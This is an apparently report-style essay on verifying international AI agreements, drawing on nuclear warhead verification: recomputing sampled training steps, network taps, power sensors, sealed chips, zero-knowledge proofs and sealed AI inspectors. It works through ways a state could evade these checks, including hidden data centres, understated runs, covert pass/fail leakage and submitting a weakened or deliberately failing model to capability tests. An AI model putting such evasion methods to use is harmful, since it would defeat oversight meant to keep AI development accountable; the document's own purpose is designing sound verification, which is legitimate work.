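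Britain and Norway tried to build an information barrier together. Because Norway has no nuclear weapons, the two countries could not discuss weapon designs, and they began with radioactive cobalt as a substitute for plutonium. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* says that verification can succeed only if both parties have full confidence in the barrier. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the device they built, which is cheap, runs on batteries, uses ordinary commercial parts and checks the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. The device works in the laboratory, but the team was still considering how to interpret its results for an unknown object in a working weapons plant.

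Britain and Norway also practised the visits, and the results may be more discouraging than those of the engineering work. In December 2010, British staff at the Atomic Weapons Establishment played hosts from a fictional nuclear state called Torland, and Norwegians played the inspectors. The hosts had orders to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer information. They gave the Norwegians no plans of the building and would not say how the warhead container was made. The inspectors could not identify the routes by which someone might remove material, or judge whether their seals and detector would work on the container. Fire and explosives rules reduced their time and made it harder to talk to one another. The inspectors left unsure where the things they had seen fitted into the dismantling process, even though the two countries are allies and had planned the exercise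 together.

Norway and the United Kingdom recommend asking why each piece of information is secret. A host can change a building's security arrangements after disclosing them, but it cannot change a warhead design that has leaked. The same distinction applies to a data centre's floor plan and a company's training methods, and a government that gives both the same classification makes inspection harder than necessary.

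### Checking against a reference warhead

The Trilateral machine checked attributes: it tested whether a few properties of the object met agreed limits. The other main approach, a template check, compares the object's whole radiation pattern with that of a genuine warhead of the same type. A template check is much harder to fool because a fake must match the entire pattern rather than only exceed a few thresholds.

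Template checks require someone to store the recorded pattern, which is secret, between inspections in a place both sides trust. They also require the first warhead to be genuine. If the host supplies a fake as the reference, every later fake of the same kind will match it. A common suggestion is that inspectors choose the reference warhead at random from missiles on alert and keep it under seal until the comparison, because a state that relies on those missiles for deterrence is unlikely to have put dummies on them.

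### Marbles and neutrons

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston object that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex and hard for either side to certify. Their alternative, published in Nature as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), avoids measuring the secret. They took the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

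The principle is easier to see with marbles. A host claims that two closed cups contain the same number of marbles, but does not want to say how many. In fact each contains 37. The host secretly puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector tosses a coin to decide which cup to empty into which bucket, and then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. He knew beforehand that he would see 100 if the claim was true, so he learns nothing from the count about how many marbles each cup held.

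Now suppose the second cup contains only 30 marbles. The host could put 63 marbles in one bucket and 70 in the other and hope that the inspector matches the buckets to the cups as planned. Half the time, the inspector will match them the other way and count 107 and 93. A cheating host therefore has a one in two chance of passing the first round and a one in 32 chance of passing five.

For a warhead, neutrons replace the marbles:

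1. The host and the inspector set up two closed containers, one with the reference warhead and one with the object to be tested.
2. The host prepares two identical arrays of neutron detectors, out of the inspector's sight. It loads each detector in advance with as many counts as the warhead will block at that point, so that each array holds a negative image of the warhead.
3. The inspector decides at random which array goes behind which container.
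4. A source sends fast neutrons through both containers, and the detectors add whatever gets through to what they already hold.
5. The inspector reads the detectors. If the two objects match, every detector shows the count it would have reached with nothing in the way.

In the simulation shown by Glaser and Goldston (2015), that count was 5,000. If the warhead lets 1,800 neutrons through, for example, the host must load 3,200 to reach the total. A dummy that let 2,000 through would need 3,000, and the host does not know which array will be placed behind which object. Glaser and Goldston put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after the first round and 95 per cent after the fifth.

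Neutrons arrive at random, which creates a subtle risk for the host. A detector that expects 5,000 neutrons will typically be off by about √5,000, or 71. If the host loaded exactly 3,200 counts every time, only the other 1,800 would vary, with a typical error of √1,800, or 42. An inspector who saw many readings could work backwards from the smaller error to the thickness of the warhead at that point. The preloaded counts must therefore vary as well, as they would if the host produced them with a neutron source. Their typical error is √3,200, or 57, and the two errors combine to

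√(1,800 + 3,200) = 71,

which is the same at every point, whatever the warhead contains.

This method protects the design only if the host is honest and careful. When the objects differ, the readings show where and by how much, so a host that cheats may reveal part of its real design along with the fraud. An honest host also reveals some information if it loads a detector incorrectly.

Philippe and Glaser (2014) chose detectors without electronics for their planned experiment. The detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. They have no software to rig and no circuit in which to hide a transmitter, which makes the double trust problem much smaller. After a successful match, the host can let the inspector study the detectors for as long as he likes, because they contain only 5,000 counts with random noise.

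### Experiments since 2014

In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston acknowledged that they still had to show that a practical system would work. The US National Nuclear Security Administration provided $3.5 million over five years. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, then used real detectors to compare arrangements of metal cubes. The system could tell whether two arrangements were the same without revealing what they were.

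Fast neutrons mainly show how much material is in their path, so they distinguish poorly between uranium isotopes. In 2018 Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a method that can identify isotopes. They sent high-energy photons through the object and then through a foil whose composition the host would keep secret, so the inspector could compare two results without being able to interpret either. The method distinguished mock-ups made of uranium and plastic from fakes in which lead replaced the uranium.

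Nobody has publicly reported such a test on an actual warhead. Warheads of one type may differ slightly because of age or repairs, and even identical ones will look different if placed at slightly different angles. Engineers would have to set a tolerance wide enough to avoid false accusations but narrow enough to catch a good fake. The main limitation is that the 2014 protocol still needs a genuine first warhead to compare others against, since Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe it as a form of template matching.

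The radiation checks that states have actually used are much simpler. Under New START, inspectors could hold a neutron detector against an object the host had declared non-nuclear. If the object gave off no more neutrons than its surroundings, they accepted the declaration. The host risked little, because if the declaration was true, there was no warhead to measure. The closest equivalent in AI would be to show that a hall contains no suitable chips, or that its chips are switched off. The agenda of a 2026 workshop for future negotiators still included how to balance confidence against intrusiveness, according to VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026).

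### Enrichment halls and chemical plants

Commercial secrets have been less of an obstacle. Between 1980 and 1983, six countries with an interest in centrifuges for enriching uranium (Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) met the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The operators wanted to keep inspectors out of the centrifuge halls because the design was valuable to competitors and to anyone who wanted a bomb. But an operator could use those halls to make bomb-grade uranium, and inspectors who stayed outside might miss it.

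The compromise allowed only four to twelve unannounced visits a year at a medium-sized centrifuge plant. The operator has to let the inspectors into the hall within two hours. They follow an agreed route, look for changes in the pipework and measure the enrichment of the gas in the pipes, while the centrifuges stay closed. Brazil objected even to this, and in 2004 it hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels. The IAEA accepted a better view of the surrounding pipes instead.

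A two-hour delay is acceptable because nobody can rebuild the pipework in that time. A data centre's operator would likewise need days to rearrange the cables that let 10,000 chips work as one machine, and inspectors could check those cables without seeing any code. But the operator could hide a training run by saving it, stopping it and using the chips to answer customers' questions long before the inspectors reached the hall.

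Since the 1990s, IAEA inspectors have also wiped surfaces in enrichment plants with cotton cloths. The dust particles they collect show what levels of enrichment the plant has produced, sometimes years earlier. The two sides have agreed to use these particles as evidence, whereas the particle in FT-34 leaked by accident. Chips, by contrast, keep no trace of what they computed last month once an operator has wiped the memory and the logs, unless someone designed them to keep a record.

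The Chemical Weapons Convention contains the most detailed rules on what a host may hide. During a challenge inspection, which one member can demand of another at short notice, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off its computers and limit inspectors to some of its buildings, which they pick at random. If it refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show compliance in another way. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. Inspectors bring an instrument with a "blinded" mode, an information barrier in routine industrial use, which reports only the sample's matches with a library of relevant chemicals.

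These rules have limits too. No member has demanded a challenge inspection. The US Senate insisted that samples taken in the United States stay in the country for analysis, although FT-34 had shown how easily a host can deceive inspectors in its own laboratory. In an AI inspection, inspectors could not let the host log off its computers, because the computers would contain the evidence.

### Warheads and weights

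| | Warhead | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What an inspector learns by looking | Some design features | Almost nothing |
| What a rival needs to make a copy | Design data, plutonium and factories | One terabyte of storage |
| How to show that two are the same | Radiation measurements, with a margin of error | A matching fingerprint |
| Effect of a tiny change | Still matches | No longer matches |
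| What a cheat would present | Something less than a real warhead | Something less than the real model |

A rival that obtains a copy of a model's weights has the model itself, while one that sees an X-ray of a warhead must still build the weapon. Inspectors can also measure the radiation a warhead emits through its container, but an encrypted file emits nothing they could measure.

Weights are much easier to match. The host only has to compute a fingerprint of each copy, which takes about 17 minutes for the example model at a billion bytes a second. Neither side needs a neutron source or five rounds of random choices. But changing a single weight prevents a match without changing the model's behaviour.

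The first reference is as much of a problem for AI models as for warheads. A host can compute the fingerprint of any file, including random numbers or a small model trained for the inspection, so the inspector needs some link between the fingerprint and a model that matters. The inspector could adapt the idea of choosing a missile on alert by collecting answers from the company's public service at random times and requiring the fingerprinted model to reproduce them. That would identify the model customers use, but not one that the company or an army keeps for itself.

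Cheating is also easier when the rule sets a maximum rather than a minimum. A state that wants to fake the destruction of a warhead has to supply something that passes for one, and a minimum plutonium threshold makes this expensive. Limits on AI usually set a maximum, so a state that has trained too large a model can easily show a smaller one instead. In a test of dangerous abilities behind an information barrier, it could submit a weaker model or one trained to fail, and the barrier would report a pass even if it worked correctly.

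A warhead check shows what an object is when it is measured, but the reference agreement is about how much computation went into a model, and the finished weights do not record that. Checkers therefore need evidence about the computation itself, perhaps including a mathematical zero-knowledge proof that it ran as declared.

### Baker's case for cautious optimism

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the nuclear record. He thinks that, with enough preparation, none of the main foreseeable obstacles to using checks built into advanced AI chips would be worse than those that nuclear verification systems have already overcome. States would have to disclose where their data centres are, but Washington and Moscow disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Chip owners may worry about having inspectors or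 foreign equipment near their secrets, but states accepted this risk in nuclear inspections too.

Baker also finds that the strongest systems for monitoring nuclear materials, missiles and tests have had no known major failures. Only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations while those systems were in force, and undetected violations would not be in the record. He acknowledges that weaker systems failed repeatedly, especially at finding undeclared nuclear sites. Governments greatly strengthened the inspections after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite them.

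Baker's optimism depends on having a secure, affordable way to check chips that protects the owner's data, and a limited inspection system that governments can expand quickly once they want to. Starting with a limited system is a sensible lesson from history, since the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. But counting on such a chip check assumes a solution to the problem that makes AI inspection so hard, and the nuclear precedent for it is less encouraging than Baker's comparison suggests. Almost sixty years after FT-34, no treaty uses an information barrier to authenticate warheads.

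Part of the reason is that no government had to make a barrier work, since the treaties of the period limited missiles and launchers rather than warheads. AI engineers can also find realistic test objects more easily than the nuclear laboratories could. The British and Norwegians had to start with cobalt as a substitute, and the designers of the Trilateral machine struggled to find objects that resembled the real ones. Anyone can download a capable open-weight model, so American and Chinese engineers could use one to test a barrier together, attack the barrier and publish its faults without exposing either country's secrets.

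## Checking computations while the weights stay on site

Inspectors of a training run can repeat parts of the work, whereas warhead inspectors can only measure a finished object. This is called recomputation, and it works because the same program gives the same result from the same inputs, apart from small differences in rounding. It can take place in a locked room at the company's own data centre, so that only the verdict leaves the building and the weights, code and training text stay inside.

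### One audit, step by step

If the software in the example training run adjusts the weights after every 20 million of the 10 trillion fragments of text, the run has 500,000 steps, each taking 15 seconds and 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. An audit under the reference agreement could go like this:

1. Before training, the company gives the joint secretariat fingerprints of its code, its settings and its text in the order of use. It generates the random starting weights from a number that the secretariat helps to choose, so it cannot start from a model it has already trained in secret.
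2. During the run, the company's software makes a fingerprint of the weights after every step, and the company sends these to the secretariat.
3. Once the secretariat has the fingerprints, the inspecting state draws steps at random. Suppose it draws step 214,308.
4. The company loads the weights from the end of step 214,307, the code and the text for the next step onto a computer in the locked room. The computer checks them all against the fingerprints.
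5. The computer repeats the step and makes a fingerprint of the new weights. If it matches the one the company submitted for step 214,308, the computer reports a pass.

A computer with 100 chips would need 25 minutes for each step, or just over five days for 300 of them. The company could not store 500,000 full copies of the training software's state, because the software keeps several numbers for each weight and each copy takes up about seven terabytes. It could save every hundredth copy, which would fill 35,000 terabytes, and do the extra work of recreating the others when inspectors ask for them. Recreating the copies needed for 300 checks would occupy the whole cluster for less than three days.

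If all the sampled steps pass, the inspecting state has good evidence for the declared total. The fingerprints form a chain from random weights to the finished model, and 500,000 steps of 6 × 10¹⁹ operations each make 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But the total leaves out any computation used to produce the training text, so the company could still benefit from a secret model by having it write the text.

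*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) traces the method to "proof-of-learning", a way for a developer to show that it had trained a model. Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea for regulators in 2023. He proposed that chips save copies of the weights at intervals and that the two sides repeat parts of the training on a neutral cluster they both trust. With a locked room on site, the weights would not need to be sent to such a cluster.

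Both states need to trust the on-site computer that checks the computations, as they would an information barrier for warheads. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) would have the inspecting state supply and guard the chips so it can believe the result, while the host controls the cables and searches people as they leave so it knows what gets out. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) would have each state bring its own computers and compare the results.

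The two computers might produce different results, perhaps because one of them is rigged. *Verde* (2025), written for customers who rent computing from providers they do not trust, describes a way to settle such disputes with little computation. The computers compare their results halfway through the calculation. If those match, the disagreement began in the second half, and if not, in the first. Repeating this on the remaining section twenty times narrows a million operations down to one, and a referee accepted by both the United States and China would have to repeat only that operation.

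### How many checks are enough

Suppose that 1 per cent of the computations in a data centre are undeclared. Each random check has a 0.99 chance of missing them, so 300 checks find at least one with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The answer is the same whether the data centre performs a million computations or a trillion, but it assumes that inspectors can sample any of them. Sampling from the company's list would never find an undeclared computation, so inspectors would have to sample chips and times instead. They might pick one chip at 3 a.m. on 9 March and ask the company to prove what it was doing. To do this, they need a complete inventory of chips.

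In a large country, inspectors would need to detect hidden runs that use much less than 1 per cent of computing capacity. A million chips provide 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, and a run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 6.9 million of them, or 0.08 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of sampling such a run, inspectors would need about 3,800 random checks a year. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure of 3,200 checks for a 96 per cent chance of detecting 0.1 per cent misreporting. This number is manageable, but chip errors could make some checks of honest work fail. If one in a thousand failed, inspectors would have about four false alarms a year, so the parties would need a procedure for repeating failed checks before anyone made an accusation.

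A company could also declare real work but exaggerate how long it took. In the example, it might declare a run of half the real size and blame slow software for the rest of the three months. Every step that inspectors repeated would pass, and the undeclared half of the computing would be enough for a secret run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, above the threshold. Inspectors could time the code in the locked room to learn how fast it should run. Baker and colleagues also suggest measuring whether the chips use more power than the declared work requires.

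### What a pass or fail can leak

If the computer in the room is rigged, it could leak secrets by encoding them in its answers. A pass or fail carries one bit of information, so 1,000 checks a day can release 365,000 bits a year, or about 46 kilobytes. At that rate, leaking the ten-kilobyte training recipe would take 80 days, and leaking the one-terabyte model would take almost 22 million years.

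The locked room therefore protects the weights extremely well, but the recipe needs more protection. One option is to release a single answer each day covering all 1,000 checks. The answers could then leak only 46 bytes a year, so leaking the whole recipe would take more than two centuries.

An honest company can also watch for coded messages, which would look like a stream of unexplained failures because it expects every check to pass. If the company tolerated at most four failures a year, a spy who chose which four of the 365,000 checks would fail could send about 69 bits, or roughly nine bytes. The answers would have to come out on a fixed schedule, since a spy could otherwise use their timing as a code. The fingerprints from the training run need a schedule too. They reveal nothing about the weights, but if they arrived every 15 seconds, a rival could see when the run stalled.

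These limits depend on a program written in advance doing all the checking. Baker and colleagues point out that whoever writes the program has to anticipate a wide range of cheating. Human auditors can follow up on something odd, but they need to see intermediate results to do it, and they will remember some of what they see. Baker and colleagues mention that volunteers could be physically isolated while they work.

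### When the same calculation gives two answers

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips perform many additions in an order that can vary, so repeating a computation honestly may produce slightly different weights and a completely different fingerprint.

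One solution is to accept small differences. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a customer checks that a company has adjusted or run a model as promised. The customer repeats selected blocks of the calculation inside a protected part of a chip and checks that the numbers match within a tolerance. The method works on ordinary equipment, but a cheat can hide data in the differences that the checker ignores. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes to measure how much data could be hidden this way. The more accurately a permitted calculation predicts each piece of output, the less room remains for smuggling out the results of a secret one.

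The other solution is to reproduce the rounding exactly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, demonstrated this in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (June 2026). According to the paper, the differences come from rounding decisions that software can predict by simulating the chip. This removes an important obstacle to recomputation, at least for a model answering questions. Training is harder to reproduce because thousands of chips pool their results at every step. The simulation may also be slow. An expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip on other hardware is about 10,000 times less efficient than using the chip itself, which would restrict the method to very small samples.

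### Cables and power meters

Recomputation checks the records a company provides. Inspectors can check whether those records are complete by monitoring the data centre, for example with network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable.

Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping every cable between the AI chips and the outside world. A passive splitter, which divides a beam of light and contains no electronics, sends a copy of the traffic to the inspecting state's processor. The processor makes fingerprints of the messages, and these leave through a second splitter so the company can confirm that nothing else goes out. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Later, the inspecting state can pick a fingerprint and require the company to produce the original message so the computation can be rerun. Because someone could hide data in the timing and certain technical fields of each message,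 the device also rewrites these using random numbers that both sides generate together.

These taps would not stop a company from secretly training a model, but they would make it hard to move or use that model undetected. No declared work could explain the traffic from a terabyte of weights leaving the building. If the company used the secret model on site to answer customers, the answers would not match those of the declared model.

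The company would have to store all the traffic for as long as inspectors might ask about it. Cankaya and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that each fragment of an answer travels separately with about 200 bytes of packaging. On that assumption, the service in the example would have to store 200 terabytes a day if it produced a billion answers daily. They estimate building a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

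Taps between the chips would reveal more about the computation, but Baker and colleagues warn that the best taps would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary equipment that sits next to the chips or even in the same package.

Scher and Thiergart, who both worked at MIRI, suggest a simpler measure that requires no access to code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. At the example's speeds, 128 chips can write about 50,000 fragments a second, or 200 kilobytes of text, so a limit of one megabyte a second would hardly affect customers. But to train one large model together, the groups would have to keep exchanging updates for all 500 billion weights. A full exchange would take more than 11 days at that speed, whereas a normal training step takes 15 seconds. Inspectors could then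 concentrate their audits on the few clusters with fast connections. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, so negotiators would have to revise the limit regularly.

Power measurements give away less than network traffic but are also less precise. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell training from other work this way if a state tried to disguise it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies this by recording the current drawn by one NVIDIA H200 chip, including while training was hidden inside work declared as answering questions. A data centre would have thousands of chips doing different things. Baker and colleagues expect all such outside measurements to have a margin of error, and a small violation could fall within it.

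### Sealed chips and sealed boxes

A chip could also produce a record of its own computations for inspectors. Many recent processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed part that runs known code on encrypted data and signs a record of what it ran. The industry calls this confidential computing. NVIDIA and Huawei have built or announced versions for AI chips, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used the technology to test a model confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. If every chip produced reliable records, inspectors would need to recompute much less.

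Each government would have to trust the other side's manufacturers, though. A signature from an NVIDIA chip depends on a secret key that an American company put there, and the Chinese government could not rule out that the US government has a copy. The US government would have the same worry about Huawei's chips. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can fully check the structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

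The host also has physical access to the chips, which are in its own building. In October 2025 American researchers showed that with such access and less than $1,000 of equipment they could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. Baker and colleagues had already called the record of such protections mixed at best, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

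Inspectors can protect a chip from its owner by sealing the server in an enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows returning inspectors whether someone has opened it. A tamper-proof one destroys the chip or makes it useless if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart describe a sealed server with a separate security processor that compares the contents of the AI chip's memory with the declared work. In November 2024 they thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That time has passed, but the work has had little funding. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for it in 2024, about the price of 140 AI chips.

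The security processor could also refuse to run undeclared work. This would make cheating much harder, but a rival that controlled the permissions could shut down a country's AI industry in a crisis. Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve any such action. A government might still prefer a device that only reports violations.

### Mathematical proofs and what they cost

With a zero-knowledge proof, neither side would need a trusted computer. The company would run the calculation on its own chips and produce a small file that anyone could check quickly. The file would prove that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given result, without revealing the weights.

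But making the proof takes a long time. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues at the University of Waterloo proved a calculation by a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. A modern AI chip can do the same calculation in about a second or less, so proving it took roughly a thousand times as long, or more. If proving takes a thousand times as long, a proof of the entire example run would occupy its 10,000 chips for about 240 years. Proving only 300 random steps would take 52 days, which is conceivable but would add 60 per cent to the length of the run.

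That estimate is generous, since training is harder to prove than answering a question. Also in 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image recognition model with 10 million weights. The example model is 50,000 times larger. Researchers have since built faster systems, but *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a version of Cankaya's proposal, still relies on recomputation and proposes switching to zero-knowledge proofs only if they become practical.

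Some advocates are more confident. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true of small calculations but not yet of a large training run. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that privacy-preserving methods would let one state be certain the other had run the correct code on the correct data. But a proof about the data a company has committed to does not show what its other chips were doing.

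### Six layers

Baker and colleagues draw on a research review and interviews with 18 experts to combine these methods in six layers. Once fully developed, each layer is meant to detect violations even if the others fail. The times in the table come mainly from Harack and colleagues. They think new devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work, but new functions inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing. The estimate for sealed servers comes from Scher and Thiergart.

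| Layer | What it would do | What exists | Time needed for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Sign records of what each chip ran | Confidential computing, not yet secure enough against a state | Several years |
| Network taps | Compare data traffic with declared work | Designs and early pilots | Several months for simple taps; perhaps two years for sealed servers |
| Power and other sensors | Show whether declared work accounts for all activity | Laboratory measurements | Several months for devices; unknown for reliable analysis |
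| Whistleblower programmes | Let employees report violations | Precedents in other fields | Little, once states agree |
| Interviews with staff | Find inconsistencies in a company's account | Precedents in arms control | Little, once states agree |
| National intelligence | Find what the other side conceals | In use today | None |

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a similar but shorter list of human audits, software, hardware and protection for whistleblowers.

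The three layers that rely on people are the most advanced, but it's difficult to say how well they would work. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would report it. But a state that planned to cheat would choose a smaller and more loyal group, and it may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. People can also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers, because tampering with chips or sensors requires help from technicians.

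### What researchers have demonstrated

Engineers have begun to test parts of such a system on real AI chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, and a testbed run by the start-up Lucid Computing, which has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of the older H100. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that also provided the sensors for the study of supply current. Both companies stand to gain if governments buy verification equipment, so their statement that verification is possible deserves less weight than test results would.

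Lucid's arrangement deals well with this conflict of interest. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. A state considering the equipment would also want its own specialists to try to defeat it.

These demonstrations are all much smaller than the 10,000-chip example cluster. They also take place in cooperative settings, as the British and Norwegian warhead inspection experiments did.

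### How soon it could work

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. However, their summary table lists rules on data centre computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many sites and that armed forces will use AI for secret work.

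Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about the technology. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and that the great majority of the methods they studied need years of research. But they think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, provided they were willing to allow more intrusive inspections. Inspectors who can count chips, install cameras and stay in the building can make up for some of the missing technology.

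The main disagreement is therefore about the security of today's chips. Harack and colleagues see potential for a rapid start using the confidential computing features that some chips already have, though they want more research on how well these features resist sophisticated attacks. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could bypass such features for now, and the attacks demonstrated in October 2025 support this view. Harack and colleagues' other scheme avoids the problem by relying on network equipment, but they acknowledge that many questions remain about how difficult, expensive and slow it would be to install everywhere.

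Inspectors who stay at a data centre for months will also learn things that a locked room would have hidden from them, so states that need an agreement quickly would have to reveal more than states that had prepared for one.

The reports do not independently confirm one another, because Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and Baker's. Shih, Song and colleagues, a wider group that includes Chinese researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* on 24 November 2026. They sort the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take further research, testing and discussions with officials and industry. Their paper shows that researchers from the two countries can agree on what to study, but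 neither government has endorsed any of the methods.

### Which rules they can check

The same locked room could serve several kinds of agreement, because inspectors could run different tests on the records there.

| Rule | What the checks could establish | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declare training runs above 10²⁵ operations | Declared runs used the stated computation, and known chips did little else | Runs in hidden data centres |
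| Limit the computation in a training run | The same | Hidden runs, and gains from better training methods |
| Do not train on certain data | The declared text passes an agreed filter | Small amounts of forbidden text |
| Do not release models with a dangerous ability | The model in service is the one that passed the tests | Abilities that the tests failed to reveal |
| Have a human approve every strike | Very little | Software and procedures in weapons |

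Baker and colleagues designed their layers for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A dangerous model that has already been trained can run on far fewer chips, so a ban on using it would be much harder to check than a limit on training it.

Recomputation, taps and proofs also cannot reveal anything about a building that inspectors do not know exists. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because a state could combine many small sites for one training run. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of random samples of chips until the end of the chips' working lives. Chips that need regularly renewed permission to work would be useless at a secret site, but they depend on tamper-proofing that is not yet secure enough.

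Armed forces may also refuse to say where their declared chips are. Harack and colleagues propose research on data centres in containers, which both sides would inspect before the military moved them to a secret location. The monitoring equipment would have to work without revealing that location.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest part of the system. If audits had a 95 per cent chance of exposing a secret run at a declared site, but inspectors had only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, the state would build one. More audits would not help, and the money would be better spent on tracking chips.

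## AI as inspector and as intelligence analyst

In the locked room, an AI system could judge unfamiliar code as a human auditor would, and its operators could erase its working memory afterwards. Intelligence agencies could use the same ability to learn more from every record that the other side must release under an agreement.

### Reading everything and answering one question

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable AI model as the trusted third party that two parties that distrust each other usually lack. Cryptography can keep the inputs to a precisely defined calculation secret, but it cannot yet handle an open-ended question about a large body of code. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data safely. The regulator and the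 company agree on a model and a prompt, the model examines the code, and the system releases only "yes" or "no".

Under the reference agreement, an inspection of the example company could go like this:

1. Washington and Beijing choose a model and record a fingerprint of its weights. They also agree on the exact question, such as "Do these records contain a training run above 10²⁵ operations that the company has not declared?"
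2. Engineers from both sides install the model on a server in the company's building, with no connection to the outside, and check the fingerprint.
3. The company loads its code, settings and logs. The server compares them with the fingerprints that the company submitted earlier.
4. The model reads everything. A separate, much simpler program blocks any output other than "yes" or "no".
5. Both sides receive the answer at the same moment.
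6. The company cuts the power, which erases the working memory, and keeps or destroys the server.

Running a model does not change its weights, so whatever it has read exists only in working memory. Shumailov and colleagues want hardware to guarantee this. They noted in early 2025 that NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips could not guarantee it, so operators would have to switch the chips off and on between uses. Destroying a server with eight AI chips would be safer and cost about $240,000, at $30,000 a chip.

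An AI model could read the training code quickly. The 50,000 lines come to about 500,000 fragments of text, which a model the size of the example model could process in roughly 13 seconds on 100 chips, using 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A person who spent five seconds on each line would need about 70 hours.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to business deals. Its example is John Harrison, the eighteenth-century clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea but waited decades for his reward because he had already shown officials how his clock worked. In the proposed scheme, AI agents for an inventor and an investor meet in a sealed environment, where the inventor's agent reveals everything. If the agents agree on a price, the system releases the invention and the payment. Otherwise, it deletes the conversation. Two governments could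 use such a scheme before signing an AI agreement, for instance to check whether their secret chip inventories both fit under a proposed limit.

### Choosing the question

Stephenson and colleagues point out that a buyer who asks only for proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds may discover that he has bought an elephant. Similarly, a checker who asks only whether one declared run matches its records could miss a suspicious program in the next folder. An AI that has read everything could take that program into account if the question is broad enough, but a question like "Does anything here breach the agreement?" leaves far more to the model's judgement than a question about a single number.

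Sometimes a single answer is enough to reveal a secret. During the Second World War, rival programmes would have learned which path to follow from the news that someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction. A "yes" to the question of whether a model can design a new kind of weapon would do the same. An inspecting state could also learn too much if it chose its own questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from more than a million, which is enough to find the value of an important training setting. The parties would therefore have to agree on the wording of the questions and limit their number.

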